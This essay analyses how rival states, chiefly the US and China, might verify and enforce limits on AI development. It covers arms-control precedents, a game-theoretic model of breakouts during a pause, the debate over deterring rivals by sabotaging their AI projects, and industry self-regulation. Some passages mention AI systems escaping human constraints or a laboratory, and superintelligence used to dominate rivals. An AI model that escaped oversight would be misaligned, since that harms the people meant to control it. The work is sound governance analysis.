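Devices attached to declared data centres are less helpful if the suspected breach is at a secret site, because inspectors may still have to enter a military base to rule out a hidden data centre there. Checking limits on research is similarly intrusive because it means reading developers' code.

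Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal confidential information. An inspector who could ask whether a model exceeded one size, then another, could soon estimate its size quite accurately. An agreement would therefore have to set the questions in advance and limit their number.

Each side must also trust that the equipment and the inspectors do only what they are supposed to do. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect each state and report only whether it had complied. But a state may suspect that the third party is biased or that its rival has infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the United Nations inspectors in Iraq.

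Both sides knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the INF inspections, but they accepted this because large violations would still be hard to hide. The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about the danger of inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it concluded that the military was resisting inspectors mainly to conceal its own waste and incompetence. Better technology might make an AI agreement safer, but leaders would still have to overrule officials who preferred secrecy.

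### How rivals have kept earlier promises

Rival states have been more successful at limiting arms when each could check the other without entering its territory. Between the wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists were almost certain to notice it. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have monitored the factories. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships until the mid-1930s, while competition in other weapons continued.

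Satellites later let rivals monitor each other's missiles, as spies had let them monitor battleships. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in 1972, by which time each could count the other's silos from space. That agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides went on to fit more warheads to each missile.

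The INF Treaty went further, and the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it by 1991. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of another treaty, New START, in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. Inspection helped these agreements work for years but could not make them outlast the political relationship that produced them.

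The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, revealed much of the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

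In biology, as in AI research, small laboratories can do dangerous work that looks like legitimate science. Open societies, too, can refuse to have such work inspected. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspection visits under the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would put American biodefence and trade secrets at risk.

The closest precedent between the United States and China is a September 2015 agreement on hacking. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The agreement did not provide for inspections, but American companies and intelligence agencies could look for intrusions themselves, and Washington had threatened sanctions. FireEye, an American security company, reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by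 groups based in China had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye linked the fall to several causes, including Xi's military reforms and American pressure.

By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, and prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations. The episode suggests that Beijing may change its behaviour when others can see what it does and threaten a penalty. It is weak evidence that the promise itself changed China's behaviour, or that the change would last.

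### Whether an AI agreement is possible

Amodei's view of an agreement with China changed during 2026. In January, he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would keep developing AI if democracies stopped, and that no meaningful enforcement mechanism could persuade them to stop too. In June, he still wrote of cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But in September, he proposed that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

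The reversal was only partial. In November, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it talked to China. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls protect their advantage in computing power. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain by slowing down under such a policy. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower stays out of the race because the leader shares knowledge with it, whereas export controls are meant to keep the follower behind.

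The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a more ambitious option, a verified pause, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. A pause has an advantage under Coe and Vaynman's theory because inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning much about the models it used to run. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell civilian from military vehicles by banning both. The cost to the civilian economy would have been enormous. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma, since states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. Shutting down AI data centres would be expensive for the same reason, and states would be more tempted to run a few in secret if the advantage from doing so were larger.

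Some critics think that China would not keep any agreement. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) argues that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order, so they do not share the American interest in stability. The argument is about arms control in general, but it would also apply to AI. Coe and Vaynman would answer that a hostile state can still have reason to comply if its rival would quickly detect cheating and respond. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article, finds that countries have made arms control agreements in tense periods as well as in calmer ones. Trachtenberg's objection is more serious where verification is weak, because the parties then have to rely on one another's intentions.

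Beijing has similar reasons to doubt Washington. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Donald Trump, who made both decisions, told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Beijing would have to consider whether Trump would sign an agreement and whether his successor would keep it.

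Chinese leaders have expressed more interest in coordination. At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

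The essay is better evidence of official concern than a diplomatic statement would be, because Party officials are an important part of the journal's audience. It does not commit China to slow down or admit inspectors, and a government that fears losing control of AI could also conclude that it should lead the field itself. But if Chinese leaders do believe the warning, they may prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which would make reassurance more useful than in a prisoner's dilemma.

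### What the two governments have agreed

By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced a dialogue and an incident hotline, and the United States said the two had also reached an understanding about military AI. None of these limits how fast either country may develop AI.

The first step was a hotline, which American officials proposed in New York on 20 September (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*) and the two governments agreed to during Xi's state visit later that week. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese one has "AI". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026) points out that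 the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because they might weaken the American lead.

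Each country decides what to tell the other over the hotline, so it poses little danger to their secrets but cannot show that either is complying with an agreement. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in one country and that country's government stayed silent, the other might never know. As of mid-November, who would staff the line and what should happen after an alert had still not been publicly explained, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The line could still keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who use it would gain some experience of working together.

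The understanding on military AI is harder to assess. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control of AI in general but no military agreement. In 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

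Neither government could easily check such a promise. An inspector would need to observe command centres during military operations to confirm that officers were making the decisions, and few places contain more secrets. The promise may still hold if both governments want human control for their own reasons. It would be least reliable in a war where waiting for a human decision meant losing.

### Chips, distillation and trust

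The Trump administration has kept chip exports separate from its talks on AI safety. Stanciuc reports that the September proposal did not include chip exports. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Commerce Department tightened export controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the summit left the dispute unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to test the improvement in relations.

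Chip controls could help enforce an agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state complies because it receives something valuable that its rival can withdraw. American chips could be that reward. Washington would allow larger sales while China kept its promises and stop them if it did not. This is impossible as long as the United States refuses to negotiate over the controls.

The offer may also lose value over time. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips, which he thinks are many years behind. But Washington cannot withhold chips made in Chinese factories, and an international registry could record them only with Beijing's cooperation.

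A second dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use by competitors.

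American officials who believe that Chinese companies have already used distillation to copy what they could through public products will be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors into the data centres that hold the models themselves. The two governments do not yet agree that distillation is wrong, whereas their 2015 agreement on hacking defined the prohibited conduct in terms both accepted.

### What the two sides might accept first

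If AI follows the pattern Coe and Vaynman found, the first real limit will cover something each country can observe from outside. The best candidate may be the size of the largest data centres. Like battleships, they take a long time to build and are difficult to hide, so a country could check such a limit with its own satellites, without admitting anyone. A limit on individual training runs would require access to declared sites, and would probably have to wait for equipment that both sides trust. Limits on research would come last, if at all.

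A limit on large data centres could also fail the way the naval treaties did. Developers could spread their chips over smaller sites and put more effort into algorithms, as the great powers of the 1930s put their money into aircraft.

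## How much time a cheated party has to respond

Between the world wars, a government that discovered a rival building an extra battleship had years to build one of its own. A developer that secretly resumed work on AI might need only months to overtake a rival that had stopped. Cheating can therefore benefit the cheater even if everyone eventually finds out.

A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint. Detection deters a breakout only if it comes within the response window, the time in which the other party can still respond before losing its position. The cheater must also expect a response, which it won't if responding would leave the other party worse off than doing nothing. In 1989, American officials studying how to verify the proposed START nuclear treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered, and having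 countermeasures ready in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) cites their work and calculates how the response window would change if two rival countries paused AI development.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead of the follower, and both agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. They continue safety research and keep doubling their compute every six months. The pause starts when the leader's AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

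If the follower cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months, twice the original lead, to catch up with a leader that stayed paused. Before the pause, 81% of the follower's progress came from knowledge that spread from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, gives a formula for this. Let *u* be the ratio of copied progress to the follower's own when the leader stops. The catch-up time is then the original lead multiplied by

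(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If the follower gets 80% of its progress by copying, *u* is 4 and the lead lasts about twice as long. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months.

### What monitoring must achieve and what it can cost

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. The two share control equally unless one breaks out successfully. A catastrophe destroys these benefits, but the costs still count.

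| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 10% | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 40% | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the rival advances | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries would race. Suppose monitoring reveals a breakout at an average rate of *m* findings per month, and the response window lasts *w* months. The chance that a breakout stays hidden for the whole window is exp(−*mw*). If the other country finds out in time, it can resume its own development, which returns both to the race. It has reason to, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6.

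A country contemplating a breakout therefore expects 3.2 if it stays hidden and 1.0 if it does not. It does at least as well by complying if

exp(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − exp(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

The chance of staying hidden must therefore be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68%. This requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, so findings must be more frequent when the window is shorter.

The other bound comes from the cost of monitoring, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each country. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will join if monitoring costs more than 1.5, which limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if 0.383/*w* is at most 0.0556, so the window *w* must last at least 6.89 months. If it is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout costs each country more than it gains by cooperating.

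With a 12-month window, deterrence requires only 0.0319 findings per month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a breakout and have a 32% chance of discovering it in time. A 32% chance is enough because a cheater loses 1.5 if the other country responds in time and gains only 0.7 if it does not.

If a government attempted a breakout anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than Gan assumes, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take 0.19 findings per month, and each country would lose about 5.2 from that much monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even with the most monitoring the countries would accept, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51% chance of success.

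### Why the window closes

During the pause, the gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but their compute keeps growing. A follower that cheats later has more chips for its own research and catches up sooner. In Powell's condition, a deal breaks down because the balance of power shifts. Here the visible balance stays the same, but a country could upset it more quickly as the pause goes on.

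| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries still prefer to cooperate at month 18 but not at month 24. They stop preferring cooperation at month 18.9, when the catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A would require cooperation to last more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

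Cheaper monitoring would help most. If it cost half as much, the countries would need only 3.45 months to respond, and cooperation would remain possible until month 31.8. By then a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled end of the pause, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not reach an agreement.

They could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan's simulations suggest that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the game's 10% risk raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation can last until month 25.5.

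The agreement ends sooner if a cheated country is slow to respond. Cooperation would last until month 14.8 if a country needed one month to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, but only until month 10.9 if it needed two. Each country would therefore want to keep its research teams ready to resume work, although that readiness might also worry its rival.

Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If compute stopped growing, the window would not shrink. This is another reason to limit large data centres, besides the fact that they are easy to see.

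A cheated party also has less time to respond when the rivals are more alike. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so an agreement would be possible only if monitoring were cheaper than in the main example. If the two countries were level, any breakout would put the cheater ahead immediately, so cooperation would depend on how large a lead had to be to be decisive. If a decisive lead were 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, cooperation could last until month 12.4, but if it were six, cooperation could never start.

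However, a leader with a clear advantage is not always easier to deal with. If the leader expected to win 55% of the control in a race, the follower would gain less from an agreement based on those shares, and cooperation would end at month 10.8.

### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan says that all the payoffs are illustrative and that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. These numbers matter a great deal. In the simulations, a race that begins at the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, twice the figure in the game. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than rejoin the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. A race would be safe enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 the agreement would no longer be worth its monitoring costs. In a milder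 version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little by avoiding a race that cooperation ends almost immediately.

The main example also counts a breakout as a success once the follower passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that stayed paused for all 36 months would still be the first to surpass human scientists, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if it can do something valuable with a temporary lead.

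Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If fear of spying made each country accept only half as much monitoring as in the main example, the effect would be the same as doubling the cost, and there would be no agreement. The problem would also get worse over time, because the window shrinks and the countries would need twice as much monitoring after two years as at the start.

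Inspectors in the model never raise false alarms, and the countries cannot renew or renegotiate their agreement. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, so the countries may still race if each expects the other to.

### Slowing down alone while a rival races

A leading country might instead slow its own companies without waiting for an agreement. In Gan's simulations, this can make the world less safe. If both countries race, the global risk of catastrophe is 80%. Capping the risk that the leader's companies may create in any month would reduce its domestic risk from 75% to 65% if it had no foreign rival, but with the follower racing, the cap raises the global risk to 97%. Making researchers use AI models that are several months old similarly reduces the domestic risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%.

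Both rules slow the leader most in the last stage of development, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to reach the same stage, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast. Spreading the delay out works better. If the leader devoted a constant 5% of its compute to improving AI and 25% to safety, the global risk would be 41%. A 12-month pause with extra safety research would reduce it to 29%, but the follower would overtake a leader that paused longer. Two countries that paused together could do so for 24 months and reduce the risk to 7%.

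These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening to stop it. If the follower instead goes on to finish as well, the risk is 99% when both race and 94% after the leader's 12-month pause. The two rules that backfired then make almost no difference, with risks of 99% and 97%. Gan's simulations show that domestic rules may fail to protect a country from a rival's AI, but the finding that they increase the danger depends on what happens after the first country finishes.

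### Threatening to sabotage a rival

The victim of a breakout in Gan's model can respond only by resuming its own work. If it thought a race too dangerous, it might prefer to stop the cheater's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to restrain rivals even without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later defended it with a colleague. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, set out its main premises:

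1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate its rivals and perhaps disarm their nuclear forces.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to show restraint, and would also be in danger if it lost control of the AI.
3. They would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
4. They could do so, because large data centres are hard to protect, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

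If all this is true and states know it, they have less reason to attempt a bid for dominance, because it looks likely to fail. Rivals would start by covertly interfering with training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets.

Nuclear deterrence works differently, because each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this in a formula. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the cost of striking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

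(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 910 when it has a 10% chance. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent of this retaliation, because the winner would completely dominate the loser. A threat must therefore take effect before anyone wins. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and add that it can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged its project.

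A state that can stop its rival's project does not need to trust the rival's promises, but the rival must still believe the state would carry out its threat to stop the project.

### Whether the threat is credible

Sabotage may only delay a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that a developer can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games the paper describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it, though the author had seen only a few such games. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without nuclear weapons.

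Hendrycks and Khoja reply that powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but would fall behind in the race while doing so.

It is also unclear how much a state would lose by ignoring the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a state would lose about as much by giving in as in an attack, since either way it loses its project. Gan's payoffs show why this matters. Suppose that holding back is worth 2.5, success is worth 3.2, and sabotage leaves the state with 2.4 because it has wasted 0.1 in effort. The state then gains by trying unless sabotage works at least seven times in eight. In the monitored agreement, a 32% chance of detection was enough to deter cheating because the cheater faced a much larger loss.

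MIRI concludes that states would probably have to threaten more than the project itself, which would make escalation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on protection and might avoid the riskiest methods. These effects would slow the race but not end it.

States may also be afraid to carry out a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges Washington to make credible commitments to punish attacks on American AI infrastructure, for instance with sanctions. More credible commitments would make a Chinese threat of sabotage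 less credible.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several precedents for sabotage, including Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. These cases show that states will sabotage a weapons programme they fear. They are less informative about the United States and China, because the Allies were already at war with Germany, and neither Iran nor North Korea could retaliate on the scale of a superpower.

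### Whether states could see a red line

A threat of sabotage also needs a red line, the point at which the sabotage would begin. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help. Wildeford and Delaney object that progress towards superintelligence is gradual and has no equivalent of a missile launch, so a rival could keep advancing in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. MIRI adds that a model trained to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, and that developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

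Foreign governments know even less. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it relied on better algorithms that satellites could not detect. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, noticing China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and concluding that it was about to build superintelligence.

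*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will help states demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a line unless it can tell whether the rival has crossed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states already spy on each other, and that in most projections superintelligence arrives months or years after a recursion starts. They also argue that a red line can be vague. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks might provoke a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit.

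This comparison is limited because automating a little more research is normal business for an AI company, while shutting down another country's power grid is plainly hostile. Even if nobody knows exactly what the response to a grid attack would be, a vague line on automated research leaves much more room for misunderstanding. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Rivals could monitor that line more easily and would have more time to respond if someone crossed it.

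### Whether the threat makes war more likely

Rehman and colleagues warn that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously watching the other for signs of a breakthrough. AI Frontiers describes how this could lead to a war that neither side wanted. A state that expected its rival to attack its AI projects might decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, since frightened states will consider sabotage whatever their doctrine. To make mistakes less likely, they want states to discuss their red lines, agree on a sequence of increasingly severe responses, and eventually accept inspections. This is a fair answer to critics who blame MAIM for the underlying rivalry. But a government that has publicly threatened sabotage may feel obliged to carry it out on doubtful evidence, because backing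 down would weaken its later threats.

The balance could also be temporary. *Against racing to AGI* warns that better surveillance and defences might make covert sabotage impossible. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be much more dangerous.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr admits that they trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so both countries would also keep up with each other's progress and disperse, conceal and strengthen their own AI facilities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient.

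Much of this disagreement is about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single advance would let one country dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. If they are right, a country whose facilities were safe from attack could still be dominated by a faster rival.

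The two strategies also interfere with each other. Sabotage can deter a country only while its AI projects remain vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja warn against strengthening those projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A country that dispersed and concealed its data centres to survive sabotage would also make them harder for inspectors to find and count, which would make a verified limit on AI harder to achieve.

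## When industries have policed themselves

States can hold rivals to a promise by threatening sabotage, but companies need a gentler method. Some have tried self-regulation, in which an industry sets rules and applies them to its own members. The American chemical and nuclear power industries each adopted it after a serious accident, with very different results.

### The chemical industry's pledge

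In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

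The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets and graded their own progress once a year, an approach that one of the association's board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A decade later, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and judged how clean the plant was by comparing its actual emissions with the prediction.

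Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began. In one statistical model, they also improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. A second model, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, showed no significant effect of membership. Few companies joined or left during the study, however, so there was little data for estimating that effect. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the faster progress after 1990 came from companies outside the programme.

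King and Lenox see signs of adverse selection, in which poor performers join a scheme to hide their poor performance. Suppose half the companies in an industry have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and half have a 5% chance, and the public can see only who belongs to the scheme. If the safer half join, people will assume that any member has a 1% risk, so the riskier companies gain by joining too. Once every company has joined, people will assume that a member has a 3% risk, the industry average, and the safer companies will have gained nothing.

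The evidence that dirty companies joined to protect their reputations is mixed. King and Lenox found no rush of such companies to join later, and existing members of the association had to adopt the programme whatever their motives. The simpler explanation that members made little effort because nobody penalised them fits the results at least as well.

### What later studies found

A company that joins a voluntary programme may differ from others in ways that also affect its pollution. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tried to correct for this by looking at a company's other plants. For example, if local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would become cheaper for Dow, but the pressure would not directly change pollution at its plant in Louisiana. An early draft found that membership did not reduce pollution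 on average. The final version estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants. The size of the effect depends on the method, but none of these studies found the improvement the industry had promised.

Accidents may be different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, estimated that membership cut accidents serious enough to kill someone or put three people in hospital by 69%. The estimate depends heavily on correcting for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, because before that correction members' plants had more such accidents than other plants. It was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

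The study offers a plausible reason for the difference. Accidents cost a company money in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent some of them cheaply with closer attention. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and much of the pollution was legal. Members may therefore have kept the promises that also served their own interests. AI developers could likewise be quick to fix failures that embarrass them with customers, and slower to spend money preventing harm to outsiders.

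King and Lenox hoped that outside certification would make the programme work, and the association made certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

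One likely reason is that the codes did not require any particular result, so certification showed only that a company had followed them. An audit that confirms only that an AI developer followed its own safety procedures would have the same limitation.

### How nuclear utilities inspected each other

In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Electricity companies realised that another accident at any plant could close them all. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told other chief executives. Rees's 1994 history, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how the industry then transformed its approach to safety.

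That December, the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO worked around 2010. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and reviewing its findings. About a third of the team were permanent staff, and the rest were on loan from other nuclear companies.

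INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose site had received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. One executive called this "management by embarrassment" in an interview with Rees, which *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes.

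Poor grades also cost money. The companies jointly owned an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged less for the sites with the best grades. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that its oversight was equally good, and might have lost its cover.

INPO could not close a plant itself, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could. In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting widespread safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Repeated inspections and letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not solve the problems. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant down, and an INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for reopening it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The case established INPO's reputation for toughness, although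 getting this result took more than three years and a government order.

INPO first sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their language because chief executives worried about the consequences. It later gave each detailed report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's own chief executive said that discussions became more candid. The public, however, had to trust an organisation whose directors ran the companies it inspected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as too lenient and questioned INPO's independence.

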